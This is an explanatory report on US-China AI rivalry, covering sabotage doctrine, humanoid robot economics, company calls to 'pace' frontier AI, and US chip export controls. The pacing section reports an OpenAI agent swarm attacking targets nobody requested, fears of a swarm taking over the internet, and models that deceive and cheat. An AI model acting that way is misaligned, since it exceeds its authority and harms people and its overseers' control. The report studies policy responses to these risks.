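Some American strategists want to use that incentive by having each government threaten to disrupt any project that seemed likely to give the other overwhelming power through AI. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI development at Meta, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Spies would discover the project and hackers would corrupt its training. As a last resort, missiles could destroy the data centre or its power supply. A country that held back could therefore act against a reckless rival before a catastrophe happened.

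A threat of this kind works only if both sides know what would trigger it. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI improves gradually. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. A government could wait too long for proof, or act on suspicion and bomb a company that was working on an ordinary product.

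Sabotage would probably also delay a rival less than its advocates hope. Engineers can keep copies of a model elsewhere, and a country that expects attacks will build hidden or fortified data centres. Sabotage short of war could do even less to slow a country's progress in robotics, which draws on thousands of factories, whereas a frontier model depends on a few very large sites. There is also a risk of conflict by accident, since a government whose training run fails for ordinary technical reasons might blame its rival.

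### Why robot makers hurry

Ageing gives both countries, especially China, a reason to want robots. China's population has been falling since 2022, and more than a fifth of its people are 60 or older. But retirements are predictable years ahead, and a factory that will be short of workers in 2035 gains little from an unreliable humanoid robot in 2027. Ageing is therefore a good reason to invest in robots early, but it does little to justify deploying them before they are ready.

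Companies learn to cut costs by producing, so moving fast does give them an advantage. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. For solar panels, the figure has been about 20%. AgiBot shipped about 19,500 humanoids between January 2025 and September 2026. If the solar figure also held for humanoids, a rival that had made 1,200 would be about four doublings behind, and AgiBot's cost per robot would be about 41% of the rival's (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The rival could sell at a loss until it caught up, or its government could keep AgiBot out of the market.

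This calculation exaggerates the advantage while trade is open, because much of the learning takes place at suppliers. A newcomer in Texas that buys Chinese actuators benefits from what the Chinese factory learned by making them for AgiBot. If tariffs or bans cut off that supply, the newcomer has to repeat the learning with American suppliers. Trade barriers therefore protect companies that start late but also raise their costs.

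Collecting data from deployed robots is a weaker reason to hurry. A company whose robots work in real shops finds out how they fail, and can use the recordings to train the next version. But a company can also collect data without robots, as Xiaomi did with handheld grippers, so it doesn't have to put an unfinished machine next to a customer.

Robot makers also suffer the consequences of their own haste more directly than AI laboratories do. If a humanoid crushes a worker's hand, the car company can cancel the contract and the worker can sue, whereas a stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into usually has no contract with the developer to cancel. Commercial pressure should therefore make robot makers more careful than the developers of frontier models, at least where courts work and accidents become public.

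### Robots that build robots

All these incentives favour a company that moves early without letting it win for good. Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, from a research group in Oxford, describes how an early lead might become permanent. It expects AI first to improve itself rapidly, and then to transform physical production in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, telling each one what to do next, so that unskilled people can do expert work.
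2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots in factories that run without people.
3. Machines on a minute scale assemble products to almost any design that physics allows.

The process would begin slowly, but Forethought thinks the amount of physical labour available could eventually double within days or weeks.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it is relative to the doubling time, the time it takes for the number of robots to double. If two countries' stocks grow at the same rate, the one that started earlier has 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times as many robots as the other. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in the latest year, a rate that doubles it in about eight years. At that rate, a country with a one-year lead would have 9% more robots than its rival. If stocks doubled every year, it would have twice as many. If they doubled every month, it would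 have 4,096 times as many, and its rival could no longer compete.

Robots could in theory double their numbers in weeks, but only after very large improvements in both software and hardware. By the estimates quoted earlier, parts for a humanoid from Chinese suppliers cost about 330,000 yuan, and a humanoid half as efficient as a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year does 40,000 yuan of work in that time. At that rate, it would take more than eight years to pay for the parts for a second robot, and it might wear out first. If it worked as well as a person for three shifts a day, it would take about 16 months. If parts also cost a tenth as much, it would take 50 days.

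Even then, building robots would take copper, magnets, chips and electricity as well as labour, and the scarcest of these would limit production. More robot miners could dig faster, but someone must first find the ore and build the mine, the smelter and the power station. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, also covers natural resource limits.

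There is also an economic limit. The calculation above assumes that each additional robot's work is worth as much as the last one's, but the millionth robot is worth less than the first because robots already do the most useful jobs. Private investors would stop buying when the next robot no longer paid for itself. A government preparing for war might keep buying, but it would have to import ore and machinery, and other countries could refuse to sell.

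Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and still achieve industrial dominance. China would start with far more factories than the United States, and its government can clear land and direct credit quickly. If China could do this, an American victory in frontier models would be less final than officials in Washington assume. That prospect could calm Beijing or alarm Washington. For now, it is too distant to justify deploying any particular robot a year early.

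### Do the two countries want the same thing?

Some observers doubt that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), American companies are focused on building artificial general intelligence, while China wants to spread AI through its economy, put it into factories and robots, and offer cheap open models to developing countries. China's five-year plan and its orders for robots fit this description. If this description is accurate, the two countries have less to fear from each other, because automating a packing line in a Chinese factory does not hold back a laboratory in San Francisco.

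But the difference between the two countries seems to be one of emphasis. Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American companies, meanwhile, are putting AI into as many offices as they can. China may also concentrate on adoption partly because it lacks the chips to do otherwise, so its aims could change, and the difference could shrink, once it had more of them.

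### The companies that want to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They wanted the government to build the capacity to slow the use of AI to develop better AI, but they did not ask for an immediate halt.

Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also used the verb "pace" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within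 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He had opposed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Studying them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could use an extra year or two well. This answers the common objection that a delay only postpones the problem, provided companies spend the time on safety.

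Amodei proposes letting outside evaluators work inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally seeking coordination with China. The New Indian Express reports that he imagines four levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. At the same time, he wants tighter chip controls and, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Anthropic makes the same case elsewhere, arguing that whoever leads in AI will shape the rules for it.

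Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, supported pacing within two days. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports his view that concentrating on safety would have drawbacks but was worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies. In a post on 14 September, he warned that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company gained too much power.

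Both men returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for American legislation, including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds its own successors. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report, explains that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety research. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

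How much waiting would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead. In passages quoted by Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and half of that lead. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. But the wait would apply to every new frontier model, so the delays would add up. Amodei therefore links slowing down with chip controls, because each month they delay China gives American companies another month to spend on safety.

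Altman's new proposal, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". He says society could relax these limits as safety methods improve. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. The measure is precise, but a model can become much better at hacking without becoming much better at predicting text, so OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

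Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its account is a first-hand example of the trust problem. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI also wants many companies to succeed and rejects the idea of a race with one winner.

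There are reasons to suspect the companies of self-interest. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that only the largest laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules would require, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei does not consider who would control the regulator. Anthropic's shares rose by 5% on the day of the second essay, so caution is not obviously bad for its business. But both companies have delayed work on their most valuable products, which is expensive if they only want to look responsible. Companies can make the same proposal out of self-interest, sincere fear or both, and the best test of it is whether the rules would also bind the companies that suggested them.

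### Trump and Xi on rules for AI

Trump rejected Amodei's first essay the day after it appeared. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In the same speech, he said the technology had "some bad elements" that "we have to be very careful in managing".

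These statements are less contradictory than they sound. Trump has agreed to talk to Beijing about AI risks, and he has signed a voluntary accord with American companies. He most clearly rejects rules written by an international body. He has left room for limited safeguards that Washington adopts alone or negotiates directly with Xi, although he has never said what they might be.

At the same summit, besides insisting on human control, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Shanghai in July, he had said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and called for shared rules, shared technical standards, and help for developing countries to build their own AI. He also wants the United Nations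 to take a leading role.

Xi therefore favours international rules more than Trump does, but he is no more in favour of slowing down. He can demand human control, open models and a role for the UN without asking any Chinese laboratory to delay its next model. These positions also suit a country whose most advanced AI trails its rival's. Making rules at the UN would give influence to the developing countries that use China's cheap models, and sharing technology widely would reduce the American companies' advantage.

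### Would China slow down?

Chinese state media treated the September essay as an attack. Global Times called it a "Cold War manual", according to Exame. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily accused the American companies of trying to hold back China's progress, please investors and win favourable policies at home. But China Daily also wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may escape human control.

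Chinese experts gave more specific replies at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal, which was relaying the South China Morning Post. He thinks regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. A model that builds its own successor without people might well fall into that category, so Gao's exception partly overlaps with Amodei's speed limit.

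Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Aviation is an awkward example, because regulators must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, however strong the demand. Gong also wants companies to be required to report incidents, and he urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. His warning supports preparing safeguards early, much as OpenAI proposes.

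Those who say China will not slow down can therefore cite Gao, the state press and Alibaba's investment plans. These are good evidence that China will not slow down because American executives ask it to, especially while they call for tighter chip restrictions on China. But they are weak evidence of how China would respond to a reciprocal offer, in which both countries would accept the same limit and could verify each other's compliance, because neither government is known to have made one. The Hong Kong speakers also don't set policy. And Beijing does restrain its industries when it sees a reason to, as it did when humanoid robot makers rushed to list on the stock exchange.

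Chinese officials could likewise argue that the United States will not slow down. They could quote its president, who promised in Shenzhen not to let anyone "control or stifle" the technology, a clearer refusal than anything Xi has said in public. If each government assumes the other will not slow down, both will race even if both would have preferred to pause.

The answer also affects what Washington should do in the meantime. The New Indian Express reads Amodei's first essay as a description of Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. It argues that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, Subversion ends when the trailing country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That seems too strong, since the size of the lead is one of the model's variables, and a country with no chance of catching up gains little by racing. But if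 the two countries are in what the model calls Trust instead, chip controls could do harm, because Beijing may take them as proof that American talk of slowing down is a tactic for winning.

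## US controls on AI chips and what they have achieved

American companies design the best AI chips, and since October 2022 the United States has limited which of them China can buy. The controls have made powerful chips scarce in China, but Chinese models are probably less than a year behind American ones. It is hard to tell how much of that gap the controls caused, or whether they have made Beijing more or less willing to discuss AI risks.

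### How a control works

An exporter needs a licence to send a controlled product to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the list of controlled products and decides on licence applications. It reviews them either case by case or under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant can justify an exception. The US government can therefore allow or block sales to a market without changing the list.

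American rules also cover goods that foreign companies make. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Under a foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses them, so TSMC needs American permission to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer. If TSMC ignored the rule, it could lose the American tools and customers it depends on.

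Controls on chips would achieve little if China could make equally good ones, so Washington also restricts chipmaking tools. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto silicon, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines and expose the finest layers several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

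### Calculating a chip's performance

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A chip can usually do twice as many calculations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers, so multiplying each speed by the bit length makes the two comparable. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

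Nvidia lists the H20, a chip it designed for China, at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion, but that figure assumes that half of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. The US rule does not count this shortcut, so the H200's speed under the rule is 1,979 trillion.

- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The main threshold is 4,800. The H20 reaches about half that threshold, and the H200 exceeds three times that threshold. The table adds figures for three other chips, also calculated from their makers' specifications.

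| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 624 | 4,992 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 | about 8,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia B200, of the Blackwell generation | 4,500 | 36,000 |

Since 2023 BIS has also considered performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones that each stay under 4,800 TPP. The controls now also cover chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just short of both tests. Its TPP is slightly too low for the first, and its density of 2.9, based on an area of about 814 square millimetres, is too low for the second.

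TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads from memory, which matters a great deal once a model is in use. A model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each one. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100, which has almost seven times its TPP. The H20 is therefore well suited to running models, though poor for training them.

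### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips and the tools to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said the rule was meant to stop China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Its chip limits applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia continued selling to China with the A800, a version of the A100 with that speed reduced to 400 gigabytes per second.

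BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test and adding the density test. It also required licences for exports to more countries, because chips could reach China through them, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Its companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the limits on chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded to the new restrictions with the H20 chip.

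In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) also extended American authority over foreign-made tools. A summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, gives the aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. These aims go well beyond keeping chips from the Chinese army, which makes it harder for Washington to insist that the controls are narrow.

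The outgoing Biden administration then tried to regulate the global supply of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented the "diffusion rule", which covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to wartime rationing. Close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy nothing, and dozens of countries in between, including India and Poland, had national caps. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, small buyers could get up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) without a licence, which the White House equated to about 1,700 advanced chips.

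The Biden administration wanted the rule to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and friendly countries, and to stop Chinese companies from getting American computing power elsewhere. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and offend countries in the middle group.

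### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter. In July the administration reversed the decision. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology, and linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the chip. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and by the quarter that ended in October Nvidia's H20 sales had fallen to about $50 million.

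Trump went much further in December 2025, when he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Among its conditions were these:

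- American customers must not have to wait longer for their own orders.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number that its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
- The exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

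Only shipments from the United States qualify, so chips made in Taiwan have to go there before they can be sent to China. This brings them to the American laboratory and lets the US government collect a 25% tariff when they arrive.

The administration's official reason for allowing controlled H200 sales to China was that they would protect the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Nine months earlier, the same administration had called the H20 too dangerous to sell without a licence, and the H200 has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The administration had changed its view of how best to compete, though chips had become no less useful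 for weapons in the meantime.

Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Li (2026) reported in July that more buyers were getting licences but deliveries were still negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported that American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting carried by Republic World (*Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, which may explain why the chips could wait there.

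On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the previous quarter. That is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong estimate of 600,000 chips. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the estimate is far too high.

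In an interview, Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His explanation is true of the Chinese government but misleading about Chinese companies, which face growing demand for computing power. Several of them had each obtained about 10,000 H200s before shipments stopped.

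### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that can't buy Blackwell chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia and train models on them remotely. The analyst Dylan Patel said in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

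The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that export rules did not cover selling computing power, because the seller sends no chip, software or technology to the customer. BIS changed its approach with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it released on 16 November and which took effect three days later. Anyone shipping advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS's stated reason is that such companies could use the computing power to train models that help with weapons, espionage and cyberattacks.

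"Large" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 758 H200s at 15,832 TPP each. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024, on Nvidia H800s, which have about the same TPP as the H200. Training it on 758 of these chips would take about five months. A model like V3 can therefore be trained without exceeding the threshold, but current frontier models need far more computing power.

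A company might try to stay under the threshold by renting a small amount of computing power at each of several sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across data centres networked to share work. Training one large model across sites without such a network would be very slow.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips legally years ago, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

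Computing for commercial recommender systems is exempt, which lets ByteDance keep using rented chips to recommend videos to TikTok's users. But the same chips can be used to recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight, so the data centre's owner would have to monitor how its customers use them, and BIS would have to trust the owner's records.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for approved companies. The rule formally repeals the diffusion rule but revives part of its approach by requiring licences for countries that are not themselves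 targets.

It also tightens a rule for chip factories, which must assume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has suitable approval. The rule is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened at TSMC, which made large numbers of processors that were ordered by another Chinese company but ended up with Huawei.

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A data centre owner could cite that request in a legal challenge.

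The rule also came out of a quarrel within the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own rule.

China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The academic Chen Hong attributed the rule to domestic pressure and power struggles between departments, a plausible explanation for at least its timing (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

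### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as powerful as the H200, they would total about 2.2 billion TPP, more than 180 times the new threshold for rented computing.

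Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, passed billions of dollars' worth of Blackwell chips to Chinese laboratories. Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July 2026 and told data centre operators to get more than half of their business from non-Chinese companies. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures should make missing chips easier to notice, since a data centre that has passed on half of its chips uses much less electricity than its reported imports would require.

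### What Chinese companies can make

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, estimates that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report by Kiến Thức, notes that Huawei gave no sales figures. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Chinese companies can easily win such shares while the US and Chinese governments keep Nvidia out, so the shares reveal little about how good the chips are or how many China has.

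Huawei concedes that its chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, and compensates by linking more of them. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Huawei plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips, and that DeepSeek will install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. At about 8,000 TPP each, these would provide 1.28 billion TPP, equivalent to about 81,000 H200s. If there are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing is holding back more than seven times the computing power of DeepSeek's new data centre.

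The main bottleneck is memory. No Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is reportedly making trial batches. The Russian technology site CNews (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei designs its own memory but doesn't reveal who manufactures it, and that other companies buy foreign memory on the grey market.

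Rising prices suggest a severe shortage of AI chips in China. Chinese AI chips became 20 to 50% more expensive within two months in 2026, and a card with an Ascend 950DT now costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Memory prices have risen worldwide, so US controls explain only part of the increase. Huawei says it can't export many chips because it can't meet demand at home.

The shortage affects training most. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. The failed run is better evidence than any market-share figure that the controls hurt, because a capable company tried to do without American chips and lost time.

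### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs, but a five-to-one ratio is plausible.

The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch estimates that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trail the best models overall by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates a lag of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks. Amodei estimates six to twelve months, though he runs a company that benefits from tight controls on its Chinese rivals.

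The gap between Chinese and American models is surprisingly small given the difference in compute. The compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so if compute alone determined capability, a country with a fifth as much would be roughly 12 to 14 months behind. Chinese laboratories have evidently made up some of the difference by using their chips more efficiently, concentrating them on a few projects, renting chips abroad or learning from American models.

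The lag cannot by itself show what the controls have achieved. Chinese models also trailed American ones before October 2022. Without the controls, the lag might now be zero, or it might be the same because American companies have more money and more experienced researchers. Chinese companies also bought large stocks of chips before each new rule, which delayed the rule's effects. The lag can also change for reasons unrelated to China. If Anthropic delays a model from November to January, for example, the lag shrinks by up to two months.

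To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would have to compare similar Chinese companies with different access to chips, or track how long the companies' projects wait for computing time, but little of this information is public. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since his remark gave American officials an argument for keeping the ban.

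### The dispute over copying

Chinese laboratories can also learn from American models through **distillation**, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

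DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's answers, although web pages in its training data contained some. This is possible because AI-written text is now common online. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges would be harder to explain as an accident, but outsiders can't check its evidence. Companies also routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so the practice is not suspect in itself.

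If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, almost a thousand times as many. Copying on this scale can't replace the main part of training, which needs the most chips. But it can help a great deal in the later stages, when a model learns to reason, write code and use tools, because even a small number of very good examples is effective there.

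Copying probably shortens the lag, but it can't explain all of China's progress. Chip controls do little to prevent copying. American companies have to identify and close the accounts responsible, and they can't stop a determined customer from saving the answers. Copying is also limited because a laboratory that relies on it has to wait for someone else to build a better model first.

### Do the controls help or backfire?

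Supporters argue that the controls delay China's progress in AI. If China has fewer chips, it will train fewer frontier models and run fewer copies of each. The number of copies may matter more than the length of the delay. A country that gets an equally good model six months later, but can run only a fifth as many AI agents, has a much smaller workforce for research or cyberattacks. The controls might also give Washington something to offer in negotiations with China. Amodei hopes that American companies will use the extra time to work on safety, but from 2022 until the autumn of 2026 they mostly used their lead to release better models sooner.

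Critics answer that the controls create the competitor they were meant to prevent. Huang argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese rivals. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to write software for Huawei's, and revenue from these new customers helps fund Huawei's next chip. Huawei has brought forward the launch of the Ascend 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also attributes Nvidia's retreat to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance.

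When Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted the imports, which is evidence against the argument that selling American chips would slow China's drive for self-reliance. That drive also predates the controls, since China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014. But the critics can reply that the sales came too late, because Beijing had already learned from more than three years of controls not to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. Both accounts fit the facts, and in either case, selling more H200s would probably do little now to slow Huawei.

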